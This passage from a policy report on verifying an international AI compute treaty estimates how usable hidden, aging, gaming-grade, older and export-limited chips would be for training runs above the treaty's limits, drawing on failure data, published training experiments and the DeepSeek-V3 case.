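Updating the old chips' firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, would help only a little. Scher and colleagues would require location tracking on any chip that receives performance or security updates. But owners can refuse the updates, and they concede that current chips' security would probably not withstand a determined state. Firmware tracking would therefore mainly find careless private owners. To find a government's reserve, inspectors would have to rely on old paperwork and on people willing to talk.

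Chip tracking is therefore the better main method, but its advantage is smallest for chips that already exist when the agreement begins. If tracking started several years before signing, the chips left untracked at signing would be older and make up a smaller share of the total. Governments could start tracking without waiting for a treaty, and Scher and colleagues list this among the steps to take now.

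### What nuclear inspectors learned in North Korea

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar accounting problem for decades. They compare the amount of plutonium and enriched uranium a country should have with the amount they can find, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". A gap does not prove cheating, because factories handle nuclear material as powders and liquids, some of it sticks to pipes, and every measurement has some error.

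North Korea is the best-known case of a wrong declaration. In 1992 it told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had separated a small amount of plutonium. The agency's samples did not fit that account and suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more than once. According to Scher and colleagues, the agency then required a special inspection based on intelligence it had received. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

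The inspectors knew that something was missing, but without access they could not establish how much. Chip inspectors could in principle get an exact count, since chips are whole objects with serial numbers. But missing chips would be harder to detect. Plutonium carries chemical evidence of when and how it was made, which is how the IAEA caught the discrepancy. An unregistered accelerator leaves no comparable trace in the registered ones.

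The draft treaty might not solve the problem of access either. It would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But each inspection would need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The current text would apparently let either country veto an inspection of its own territory.

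### How a hidden stock ages

Chips fail, and how quickly a hidden stock shrinks depends mostly on how hard its owner uses it.

The best-known failure figures come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, faulty GPUs and GPU memory interrupted the run about 220 times. If each fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost 1.3% of its chips in those 54 days, or about 9% in a year. The true loss must have been lower, because some chips work again after a restart or a repair. But these were new chips with full support from Nvidia, and failures may become more common with age. One critic of *Plan A* had the impression that most GPUs break after about five years of use.

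At a steady loss of 9% a year, 62% of the chips would be left after five years and 39% after ten. The 500,000 H100-equivalents in the *Plan A* storyline would shrink to about 195,000 in a decade. These losses matter in that scenario because, according to Astral Codex Ten, its forecasters calculate that a hidden project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

A lack of spares could make the losses much worse. If each chip in an eight-chip server has a 9% annual chance of failing, fewer than half of the servers will still have all eight working after a year. Moving working chips between damaged servers can limit the loss to little more than the failed chips, but an owner who can't do this may lose the use of many healthy ones too. These repairs take skilled technicians and parts, and Scher and colleagues want governments to watch the chip repair trade as well as the smugglers.

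Lost software support is a slower problem. Nvidia's main programming software dropped support for the V100 in 2025, eight years after the chip came out. Older versions still work, so a hidden cluster could keep using them. Its owner would gradually lose access to training methods written for newer software, and would be left with security flaws that newer versions had fixed. Those flaws would pose only a modest risk to a cluster cut off from the internet.

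Chips that stay switched off avoid most of the wear from heat and heavy use, so an owner could keep them in reserve and start them only for a single run. At Meta's failure rate, the owner would lose at most about 2.5% of the chips in a 100-day run. However, there is little public evidence on how well accelerators survive years in storage.

Ageing would therefore seriously hinder a long secret program that needs hundreds of thousands of chips, but it would do little to stop a violator who only wants to break a low limit. If someone hid 2,000 H100s, less than 0.01% of the 2025 stock, and used them constantly for ten years, about 780 would still work at the 9% a year failure rate. At 40% utilisation, those could perform 10^24 FLOP in 38 days.

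## Can gaming graphics cards train large models?

Gaming cards can train small language models efficiently, and about 1,750 of them could probably reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. There is much less evidence about larger runs. The largest experiment described below used 96 cards, and simple arithmetic suggests ordinary training methods would leave most of the cards idle in a 10^26 FLOP run.

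Inspectors would find gaming cards harder to count than accelerators, because shops sell the cards to the public one at a time and owners resell them freely.

### Two gaming cards next to an H100

| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit training speed (trillion FLOP per second) | 165 | 210 | 989 |
| Memory | 24 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (how fast the chip reads its own memory) | 1.0 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3.3 TB/s |
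| Links between cards, both directions added | 64 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Power | 450 W | 575 W | 700 W |
| Price | $1,599 at launch | $1,999 at launch | about $30,000 |

Most of the figures for the H100 and the RTX 4090 come from *LLMQ* by Schultheis and Alistarh (2025), who wrote software for training on gaming cards. The technical figures for the RTX 5090 come from *Puro-2B* by Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The RTX 4090's launch price comes from the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia Reveals Ada Lovelace GPU Secrets*.

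Gaming cards offer more speed for the money. Schultheis and Alistarh assume a price of $2,000 for an RTX 4090, which gives it about 2.5 times as much 16-bit speed per dollar as an H100. Luo, Cui and colleagues get a similar ratio, 2.7, for the RTX 5090 against the H200, a later version of the H100 with more memory. However, they compare the cost of owning the gaming card with the price of renting the H200, which includes the rental company's profit.

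Gaming cards train models more slowly than their highest listed speeds suggest. Training involves multiplying many pairs of numbers and adding up the results, and developers usually keep the running totals in 32 bits to limit rounding errors. Nvidia restricts its gaming cards to half speed in this mode. *RTX 4090*, a specification page from the cloud marketplace Vast.ai, lists 330 trillion operations per second with 16-bit totals and 165 trillion with 32-bit totals, which is the relevant figure for most training.

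At that speed, six RTX 4090s match one H100 but draw almost four times as much power. The next table shows how many cards would be needed to reach three of the limits in 100 days, again assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s | RTX 5090s | RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | about 30 | 140 | 175 |
| 10^24 | about 290 | 1,380 | 1,750 |
| 10^26 | about 29,000 | 138,000 | 175,000 |

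At $2,000 each, 1,750 RTX 4090s would cost $3.5 million, excluding servers and networking. A company or a wealthy individual could easily afford that. However, such a cluster might not achieve 40% utilisation, because gaming cards have small memories and slow links.

### How to fit a large model into small memories

The 1,120 gigabytes needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model fill 14 H100s, but they would fill 35 RTX 5090s or 47 RTX 4090s.

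These numbers leave no room for activations, the intermediate results that a model produces as it processes text and that the training program reuses to calculate corrections. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters. The model itself needs 128 gigabytes during training, and one passage of 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) adds 68 gigabytes of activations.

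A gaming cluster has plenty of memory in total, but the small amount on each card is a problem. The 1,750 RTX 4090s have 42 terabytes between them, while the 290 H100s that match their speed have only 23. But each RTX 4090 has just 24 gigabytes, compared with 80 on each H100.

One remedy is to discard most of the activations and recalculate them when needed. Processing the text accounts for about a third of the arithmetic in training, so doing all of it twice adds about a third to the work. This is still better than storing the activations in the server's ordinary memory. Luo, Gao and colleagues found that an RTX 4090 could recalculate a layer's activations 2.4 to 5.8 times faster than it could fetch them back. Developers often recalculate activations on data-center chips too, so not all of the extra work comes from using gaming cards.

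The parameters and their running averages can go into the server's ordinary memory, because each card needs only a few layers at a time. With this method and others, Schultheis and Alistarh trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single gaming card with 16 gigabytes. The system built by Luo, Gao and colleagues uses about 20 bytes of server memory per parameter, or roughly 650 gigabytes for a model with 32 billion parameters. At that rate, a 70-billion-parameter model would need 1.4 terabytes in every server that held a full copy.

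The server's main processor also has to apply the corrections, which it does slowly. One earlier system took 9.6 seconds per step for a 32-billion-parameter model. Newer software hides this delay by letting the cards start the next step with slightly outdated parameters. Earlier studies found that a lag of one step does no harm.

### How long the cards wait for one another

Gaming cards lack NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between the chips in a server, so they communicate over PCIe, the standard connection inside ordinary computers. NVLink is more than ten times faster than the RTX 4090's version of PCIe, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

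Sending the 70-billion-parameter model's 140 gigabytes of corrections takes 0.3 seconds between H100s, 2.2 seconds between RTX 5090s and 4.4 seconds between RTX 4090s. These times assume the links run at their peak one-way speed, which is half the figure in the table of specifications.

Averaging the corrections takes longer than sending them once, because with eight chips each has to send 1.75 times the original amount, and real links run below their peak speed. Luo, Cui and colleagues measured 14.75 gigabytes per second for this exchange on eight RTX 5090s. At that speed it would take 17 seconds, compared with about half a second over NVLink at its peak.

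Part of the delay comes from a choice by Nvidia, whose driver (the software that controls the card) blocks direct transfers between gaming cards. The data therefore has to pass through the server's main memory. The Tsinghua team modified the driver and reached 27.34 gigabytes per second, which would cut the exchange to nine seconds. A treaty should therefore not rely on limits that a manufacturer sets in software.

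No gaming card could hold all 140 gigabytes, so the model would be split across several. If 47 cards share it, each exchanges only its own 3 gigabytes with the matching cards in other groups. The Tsinghua team's network gave each eight-card server 400 gigabits per second. On such a network, the exchange would take about one second in a cluster of 1,750 RTX 4090s. If the cluster processed four million tokens per step, a common amount for models of this size, each step would take about 15 seconds of computing, so waiting for the exchange would add only about 7 percent.

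The larger loss comes from splitting the model across cards. In an H100 server, eight chips can work on the same layer at the same time because NVLink is fast enough for them to combine their results several times per layer. Gaming cards can't exchange data that quickly. Luo, Gao and colleagues cite an earlier study of gaming servers in which communication took up about 70% of the training time with a related method that reassembles every layer's parameters on every card.

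Researchers therefore arrange gaming cards in a pipeline. Each card holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next card, as on an assembly line. This needs little communication, but the last card has nothing to do until the first results arrive, and the first card later has to wait for corrections to come back. For a simple pipeline, the idle share of the time is

idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (pieces + stages − 1)

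where the stages are the cards in the line and the pieces are the portions of text that pass through it in one step. With 47 stages and 400 pieces, the cards are idle for 10% of the time. With 27 pieces, they are idle for 63%.

The smaller number is realistic here. Four million tokens make about 1,000 passages of 4,096 tokens each. The 1,750 cards form 37 pipelines, so each pipeline gets about 27 passages per step. With H100s, two eight-chip servers can hold the whole model, so a pipeline has just two stages and is idle only about 2% of the time.

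Making the pipelines longer or shorter would hardly reduce idle time, because the number of pieces of text per pipeline changes along with the number of stages. The idle share stays close to the number of cards divided by the sum of cards and pieces in the whole cluster. To keep more cards busy, the owner has to cut the text into more pieces.

*MEPipe* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this by cutting each passage into slices that follow one another through the pipeline, and scheduling them so that each card stores fewer activations. Eight slices per passage would reduce the idle share in the example from 63% to about 18%, though this is a rough estimate because the slices do not all take equally long. Even so, it makes 40% utilisation plausible for a run of 10^24 FLOP.

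It does not do the same for 10^26. If the owner of 175,000 RTX 4090s used 16 million tokens per step, four times as many, and cut each passage into eight slices, the cards would still be idle about 85% of the time. Even larger steps would keep them busier, but beyond a certain size the extra text in each step improves the model very little. Low-communication training is another option, but it has drawbacks too. Better scheduling might also reduce the idle time, though no one has published a test of it at close to this scale.

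### What researchers have trained on gaming cards

The published experiments are much smaller than a run of 10^24 FLOP. Most measure training speed over a short stretch and do not produce a finished model. The exceptions are the Tsinghua team's language models, some small test models and image generators such as *Asuka-FM* (2026).

| Source | Cards | Model | What the researchers ran | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
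| Luo, Cui and colleagues | 24, then 96 RTX 5090s | 2 billion parameters | Full training | 73% utilisation, then about 59% (8-bit and 16-bit mixed) |
| Sun and colleagues | 64 RTX 4090s | 13 billion | Speed test | About 70% utilisation (published as 35%) |
| Schultheis and Alistarh | 4 RTX 4090s | 32 billion | Speed test | 65% utilisation in 16-bit, 51% in mostly 8-bit |
| Luo, Gao and colleagues | 8 RTX 4090s | Up to 32 billion | Speed test | At least 76% of the speed of 8 data-center chips |
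| *Asuka-FM* | 1 RTX 4090 | Image generator | Full training, 149 hours | 51% utilisation |

The Tsinghua run is the most informative because the team trained a model to completion, on 1.4 trillion tokens in 17.6 days. At the usual six operations per parameter and token, that is about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, so a university group using gaming cards can exceed the level at which the draft by Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring. The team puts the computing cost at less than $6,900, not counting failed runs, data preparation, networking and salaries. The best version came close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba that is far from the frontier.

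When the team went from 24 cards to 96, the useful speed of each card dropped by 19%, from 238 to 192 trillion operations per second. At that speed, about 600 RTX 5090s could perform 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. This is fewer than the 1,380 in the earlier table because the team did most of its arithmetic in 8 bits. But the speed per card would probably keep falling as the cluster grew. A 2-billion-parameter model is also unusually convenient because it fits on two or four cards.

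Sun and colleagues tested a larger model under more typical conditions. Their 64 RTX 4090s took about as long per training step as 32 A100s, which cost far more. They report 35% utilisation, which looks low next to the other results, but they seem to have calculated it from the card's higher peak speed of 330 trillion operations per second. Each card performed 116 trillion useful operations per second, or 70% of its lower peak speed. In 100 days, the 64 cards could perform about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

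Utilisation is this high despite the penalties partly because the cards are slow. A slow chip takes longer over its calculations, which gives the data more time to arrive. Schultheis and Alistarh saw this when they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on two gaming cards. The RTX 5060 Ti has only a third of the RTX 4090's computing speed but an equally fast connection, and it reached 70% utilisation against the 4090's 61%. The clusters' small size also helps, since none of them comes near the point where the cards run out of pieces to work on.

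A model that fits on a few cards may still take far too long to train on them. The four RTX 4090s in the table processed 3,400 tokens per second with the 32-billion-parameter model. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, or 640 billion here, which would take those four cards six years.

Gaming cards are more useful for fine-tuning an existing model, which takes much less computing. Luo, Gao and colleagues compared eight RTX 4090s with eight A800s, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China. The gaming cards reached at least 76% of the A800s' speed on every model tested. The comparison somewhat favors the gaming cards, because they ran the team's new software while the A800s ran older programs. The new software also made the A800s up to 1.47 times faster on the larger models.

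The same server could also fine-tune a 235-billion-parameter model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. About 175 RTX 4090s would need 100 days to reach the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training, and much useful fine-tuning takes far less compute than that.

### How many cards could a state collect?

The most detailed public forecast is *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It estimates how many gaming cards Chinese buyers could stockpile by 2035 to get around American restrictions on accelerators. The web page gives no date, but the paper probably dates from 2024, because it recommends that Congress approve a budget request for 2025 and treats GPT-5 as a future model.

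IAPS simulated three scenarios. In the baseline, the buyers import cards legally and try not to provoke tighter controls. IAPS considers this likely if the controls on Chinese chip-making largely succeed and the rules for gaming cards stay much the same. In the second scenario, the buyers invest massively and keep broad access to the market. IAPS calls this implausible, because the US government would react, and treats it as an upper bound. In the third, enforcement improves, so the buyers can import fewer cards legally and have to smuggle others.

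A well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards in ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that to roughly a third. IAPS expected the stockpile to provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as the accelerators China would make itself. IAPS thought this would be enough to repeat GPT-4's training quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much compute as it expected GPT-5 to use, but not enough to keep up with the frontier.

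In theory, 175,000 RTX 4090s could reach the limits discussed here, because their combined peak speed would match that of the 29,000 H100s needed for 10^26 FLOP. The main problem is idle time in such a large cluster. IAPS based its performance penalties on published research and interviews with experts in distributed computing. It concluded that the practical problems were "likely manageable" with substantial engineering, which would leave gaming cards with only somewhat lower throughput. Later experiments support that conclusion for clusters of up to about a hundred cards, but it looks too optimistic for hundreds of thousands unless training methods change.

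Events have overtaken several of the forecasts:

- OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. A stockpile that reached the expected GPT-5 level within five years of the study would match a model that was by then several years old.
- IAPS wrote that developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of data-center chips. On the same assumptions as above, Grok 4 would have needed about 146,000 H100s for 100 days.
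- IAPS estimated that data-center chips would be about three times faster than gaming cards for large training runs in 2025, and about five times faster in 2035.

The estimate of three still holds for the older pair of chips. An H100 at 40% utilisation does about 3.4 times as much useful work as each RTX 4090 did in the test by Sun and colleagues. But the best data-center chips of 2025 were Nvidia's Blackwells, and one of these, the B200, has more than twice the computing power of an H100. If a B200 runs at 40% utilisation and an RTX 5090 at 70%, the B200 is more than five times faster. The gap that IAPS expected for 2035 therefore probably existed by 2025.

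IAPS also thought that the incentive to stockpile gaming cards would depend on the alternatives, including Chinese accelerators, smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. Smuggled accelerators turned out to be plentiful. Epoch AI's median estimate for the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is about four times that of a million RTX 4090s, which would equal about 167,000 H100s. Gaming cards would become more attractive under an agreement that tracked accelerators closely. The first cards to go into a hidden cluster could then be ones that people already owned, which IAPS's import scenarios do not cover.

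### Licences, breakdowns and rebuilt cards

Nvidia's driver licence forbids using its gaming cards in data centers. A government breaking a treaty would be unlikely to obey it, but the licence has practical effects. Owners who ignore it may lose support and warranty cover, and Luo, Cui and colleagues found no widely available public service that rents out RTX 5090s. A treaty violator would probably have to buy the cards and run them without Nvidia's help.

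The cards are also awkward to fit and cool in a data center. Manufacturers design them for desktop computers, with thick coolers and fans that blow hot air into the case, and eight RTX 5090s give off up to 4.6 kilowatts of heat. These problems are manageable, since the Tsinghua team ran eight cards in each server for its entire project.

Breakdowns matter more as the number of cards grows. If gaming cards failed as often as the H100s in Meta's Llama 3 run, a 100-day run on 1,750 cards would stop about 44 times, compared with 7 times on the 290 H100s that match their speed. An owner could tolerate this by saving the model's state regularly. With 175,000 cards, a failure would interrupt the run about every half hour. Gaming cards could well fail more often than this, because engineers generally expect data-center chips to be more stable.

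IAPS cites news reports that Chinese workshops rebuild gaming cards for AI work, fitting them with larger memory chips or converting them to a shape that suits servers, and that resellers stockpile them. Doubling the memory of an RTX 4090 would cut the number of cards needed to hold the 70-billion-parameter model from 47 to 24. It would also leave more room for activations and reduce the need to recalculate them. But the rebuilt card would be no faster, and its links would be just as slow. The cards would also be idle for about as long as before, because twice as many pipelines would have to share the same text.

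### What export rules do about gaming cards

The United States first restricted exports of a gaming card in October 2023, when new rules covered the RTX 4090, as PC Gamer's *No more Nvidia RTX 4090 GPUs for China* reports. A chip's score under the rules is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and the limit is 4,800. The RTX 4090 scores about 5,300 at its higher 16-bit speed, and the RTX 5090 scores about 6,700 at its 4-bit speed.

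Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090D, a slightly slower card for the Chinese market. It was still legal to export in April 2024, according to PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China*. The lower speed makes almost no difference to someone assembling a cluster, since a few more cards make up for it.

High-end gaming cards above the limit need a licence for China, but according to IAPS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, could exempt them because manufacturers do not design or market them for data centers. IAPS recommended keeping this distinction for the time being, because nobody had proposed a technical definition that chip designers could not get around. It also recommended refusing exceptions for blacklisted buyers and for any future card that suits large AI workloads well. Washington has changed its chip rules several times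 since, so the details may be different now.

The best gaming cards have reached China regardless of the current rules. In 2026, Luo, Cui and colleagues trained on 96 RTX 5090s with help from a Chinese investment firm, when policy and cost kept them from getting Nvidia's Blackwell data-center chips.

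## How useful are older and export-limited AI chips?

Older data-center chips suit a hidden cluster better than gaming cards. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which about 930 of Nvidia's A100s, a chip from 2020, could reach in 100 days. A100s also have enough memory and fast enough links between chips to train large models without the long waits that hold back gaming cards. Chips that Nvidia weakened for export can work well too. DeepSeek trained V3, one of the strongest models of its time, on chips whose links Nvidia had deliberately slowed.

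### Four generations of chips

| | V100 (2017) | A100 80GB (2020) | H100 (2022) | B300 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP per second) | 125 | 312 | 989 | 2,250 |
| 8-bit floating-point speed | none | none | 1,979 | 4,500 |
| Memory | 16 or 32 GB | 80 GB | 80 GB | 268 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.9 TB/s | 2.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Links between chips, both directions added | 300 GB/s | 600 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s |
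| Power | 300 W | 400 W | 700 W | 1,200 W |

The V100's figures come from NVIDIA (2019). Those for the B300, a Blackwell chip, come mostly from SemiAnalysis' specification page, *NVIDIA B300*. It lists the B300's power as 1,900 watts, including the chip's share of the power used by the rest of the system, while the trade site Wccftech gives a maximum of 1,400 watts for the chip alone.

Manufacturers' speed figures may need to be halved. NVIDIA's H100 data sheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but this assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips half of the numbers and that developers rarely use in training. NVIDIA's table of eight-chip servers also assumes sparsity in its figures for Blackwell. An inspector who missed the footnote saying so would think a violator needed only half as many chips as it does.

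The next table shows how these differences affect a training run, assuming the usual 100 days, 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation. It uses the 32-gigabyte V100.

| | V100 | A100 80GB | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for 10^24 FLOP | 2,300 | 930 | 290 | 130 |
| Chips for 10^26 FLOP | 230,000 | 93,000 | 29,000 | 13,000 |
| Chips to hold a 70-billion-parameter model | 35 | 14 | 14 | 5 |
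| Memory per trillion FLOP per second | 0.26 GB | 0.26 GB | 0.08 GB | 0.12 GB |
| Link speed per trillion FLOP per second | 2.4 GB/s | 1.9 GB/s | 0.9 GB/s | 0.8 GB/s |

### Which gaps only add chips

Slower, less energy-efficient chips make a training run more expensive but do not limit the kind of model it can produce. To match the speed of H100s, a developer needs about three times as many A100s, which use about 1.8 times as much electricity for the same work. With V100s, the developer needs eight times as many chips and 3.4 times as much electricity as with H100s.

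The A100's lack of support for 8-bit training also mainly means that a developer needs more chips. Training programs store numbers in floating-point formats, which can cover very large and very small values with few bits. NVIDIA's A100 data sheet lists 8-bit arithmetic only for whole numbers, and 8-bit floating point arrived with the H100. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications in this format. In its tests on two smaller models, the loss, which is the usual measure of training error, stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training. A developer without 8-bit support can therefore train the same model just as well in 16 bits, but needs up to twice as many chips and more memory for activations.

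H100-equivalents can overstate how useful an A100 is for training. An 8-bit count like Epoch AI's treats an A100 as about a third of an H100, because it includes the A100's whole-number arithmetic. If the H100's owner trains in 8 bits and the A100's owner has to use 16, the A100 is worth closer to a sixth of an H100.

The V100's 16-bit format covers a narrow range of values, so small corrections can turn into zeros during training and large ones can overflow. V100 users have to keep rescaling the numbers, and large runs are less stable. The A100 added BF16, a 16-bit format that gives up some precision for a much wider range. Large models can still be trained on V100s, as OpenAI did in 2020 with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

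Memory and links do affect what an owner can train efficiently. Older data-center chips do well in this respect because their links are fast relative to their computing speed. As with H100s, the eight chips in a server can split the work of each layer, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs a pipeline of only two A100 servers or five V100 servers. In the earlier example, a run of 10^24 FLOP with four million tokens per step, a simple pipeline would leave the A100s idle about 6% of the time and the V100s about 19%, compared with 63% for RTX 4090s.

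This is only true of the V100 and A100 versions built for eight-chip servers. Nvidia also sold both chips as plug-in cards. The V100 card's link runs at 32 GB/s, half the speed of the RTX 4090's, and the A100 card's fast link joins only two cards. Someone who bought old stock without checking the version would lose much of the advantage over gaming cards.

### Why the A100 80GB keeps its value

An A100 80GB has as much memory as an H100 and about a third of the speed, so a group of A100s has about three times as much memory as a group of H100s with the same total speed. 32-gigabyte V100s have the same ratio of memory to speed as these A100s, but a group with the same total memory needs many more chips.

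The extra memory is most useful when something limits the speed of each group of chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets such a limit by requiring registration only above sixteen H100-equivalents (16-bit). *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) compares groups of chips just below that size. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, while 50 A100s have 4,000. At 16 bytes per parameter, the H100s can hold a model with 80 billion parameters and the A100s one with 250 billion. The A100s are also slightly cheaper, at $350,000 compared with $400,000 by Rahman's prices. Rahman, who works at MIRI, the draft's publisher, proposes closing the gap by limiting memory as well as speed.

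A single large site gains less, since 290 H100s already have far more memory than a 70-billion-parameter model needs. But many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which need a lot of memory for the amount of computing they do because they send each token to only a few of their many small networks, called experts. V3 computes with only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, but all of them must be held in memory during training. At 16 bytes per parameter, that takes about 10.7 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 134 A100s or H100s.

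Memory bandwidth matters too, because it largely determines how fast a chip can generate text. The A100 has about 60% of the H100's bandwidth, so it is better at generating text than its computing speed suggests. Developers now generate large amounts of text during training, both for training data and for reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers to a problem and learns from the ones that work.

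The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, less than half the A100's speed, but has 96 gigabytes of memory. According to IFP, a Washington think tank that campaigned against H20 sales, it is slow for training but 20% faster than the H100 at running models. Together, 106 H20s would stay below the draft's threshold of sixteen H100-equivalents and have about 10 terabytes of memory, almost enough to hold V3 during training. Training a model of that size from scratch on these chips would take years, but improving an existing one would take much less time.

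### How DeepSeek coped with slow links

Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the export rules of October 2022. It is an H100 with its link speed cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Relative to computing speed, its link is about as slow as the RTX 4090's. IFP says Nvidia could sell the H800 in China for nearly seven months before the US government blocked sales.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a main training run on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took just over 54 days. At six operations per active parameter per token, the run used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the cluster would have passed the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP after about 16 days.

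Mixture-of-experts models are hard to train over slow links. V3 has 256 experts in each expert layer and uses eight of them for every token, so the chips constantly have to send tokens to one another. DeepSeek found that this communication took about as long as the computing, so chips that waited for it would have been idle about half the time.

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, describe what the company's engineers did about it:

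- They stopped splitting single layers across the chips of a server during training, because this method needs the fastest links. To make the model fit without it, they saved memory elsewhere, for example by recalculating some activations.
- They wrote a new pipeline schedule, DualPipe, which feeds text in from both ends of the pipeline. While a chip computes on one portion of text, it sends and receives the data for another.
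- They changed the model so that each token goes to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the network once per server, and the links inside the server pass it on.
- They sent tokens to the experts in 8 bits, which halved that part of the traffic.
- They gave every chip its own 400-gigabit network connection, to make up for some of the speed that the internal links had lost.

Up to 20 of the 132 processor units on each chip still handled data transfers during training instead of computing. The chips were also idle for about 10% of each step because of gaps in the pipeline.

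Zhao and colleagues report 39% or 44% utilisation, depending on how they count one part of the arithmetic. That is close to the 40% assumed for H100s in this report's tables. But they measured utilisation against the chip's 16-bit peak, although most of the work ran in 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high. DeepSeek did not train the same model on H100s with full-speed links, so nobody knows exactly how much the slower links reduced performance.

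V3's training steps were unusually large, reaching about 63 million tokens each by the end. Large steps keep more chips busy. If a whole run could use steps of that size, the idle time estimated earlier for 175,000 RTX 4090s would fall from 85% to about 58%, which is still too high to be practical.

The case shows that cutting link speed by more than half did not stop a skilled team from training a strong model. It is much weaker evidence about older chips, because apart from its links the H800 is nearly as good as an H100, with the same memory and 8-bit arithmetic. On A100s at 40% utilisation, the same run would have needed about 5,600 chips for 54 days. The A100s would have had faster links relative to their computing speed than the H800s, but they could not have used DeepSeek's 8-bit methods.

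The DeepSeek case also provides little evidence about hiding a cluster, because the company ran its chips as one cluster on a fast, specialised network and published how it did so. Its $5.6 million figure for the training assumes rented chips and leaves out earlier research and experiments. Its engineers also wrote low-level code that few teams could have produced at the time. DeepSeek has since released much of that code, which would make it easier for a later violator to get started.

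Zhao and colleagues say their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. Training V3 therefore provided no evidence that the same methods would work for a 10^26 FLOP run, which would need about 29,000 H800s for 100 days.

### How many older chips are left?

There is no reliable public count of the V100s and A100s that still work. Rahman says A100s exist "in large quantities" but gives no number. The best figure for an export-limited chip comes from IFP, which estimated that China had about a million H20s just before the United States blocked sales in April 2025, with another 1.3 million on order. A million H20s are about as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as 150,000 H100s. Chinese companies bought these chips legally, so they would enter a hidden cluster only if someone left them off a declaration.

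How long operators keep their chips is also uncertain. Large cloud companies generally depreciate servers over five or six years, but this is an accounting choice, and chips can work for longer. If the 9% annual failure rate derived earlier from Meta's H100s also applied to older chips, about 57% of the A100s from 2020 would still work after six years of constant use, and about 43% of the V100s from 2017 would still work after nine. These estimates are rough, and the earlier doubts about the failure rate apply here too.

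Little is known about where chips go after their first owners replace them. Smaller cloud companies, dealers and universities probably take some, and others become spare parts or scrap, but this is a guess based on the general trade in used servers. The smuggling cases show at least that people still buy old chips. Prosecutors in the Janford Realtor case described the export of 400 A100s, several years after the chip went on sale.

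A precise count of working A100s would matter little if the training limit were low. Suppose, for illustration, that a million still work. A violator would need 930 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, to reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, but about one in eleven to reach 10^26. At Rahman's price of $7,000 each, the 930 chips would cost $6.5 million. At the cost per chip that Zhao and colleagues estimate, a network like DeepSeek's would add about $4 million.

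### Old and new chips in the same run

Someone who collected chips from several sources would probably end up with more than one type. In ordinary training, all the chips must finish a step before the next step can begin, so if each chip gets the same amount of text, the faster ones have to wait for the slowest.

If every chip in a cluster of 150 H100s and 450 A100s got an equal share of the work, the H100s would be idle 68% of the time. The cluster would be no faster than 600 A100s, which is 35% below its chips' combined speed, and would take about 155 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. With equal shares, adding A100s to a group of H100s speeds it up only if there are at least 2.2 A100s for every H100, and adding fewer slows it down. For V100s, the minimum is almost seven for every H100.

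Dividing the text unevenly reduces this loss. If each H100 processes three passages for every one that an A100 processes, both types finish at nearly the same time. The loss falls to about 3%, and the run takes 103 days.

Dividing the model unevenly works less well because faster chips don't have proportionally more memory. Suppose an H100 server and an A100 server form a pipeline for the 70-billion-parameter model. To keep both busy, the H100 server would have to take 76% of the layers, which need about 850 gigabytes of memory, but it has only 640. If it took as many layers as it could hold, the pair would reach 56% of their combined speed. An owner would do better to build each pipeline from one type of chip and give the faster pipelines more text.

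Mixing chip generations also loses performance because older chips lack some newer number formats. The simplest way to keep results consistent is to use a format that every chip supports. For H100s and A100s, that means a 16-bit format, so the H100s lose the benefit of their 8-bit circuits. Adding V100s would also rule out BF16, one of the 16-bit formats.

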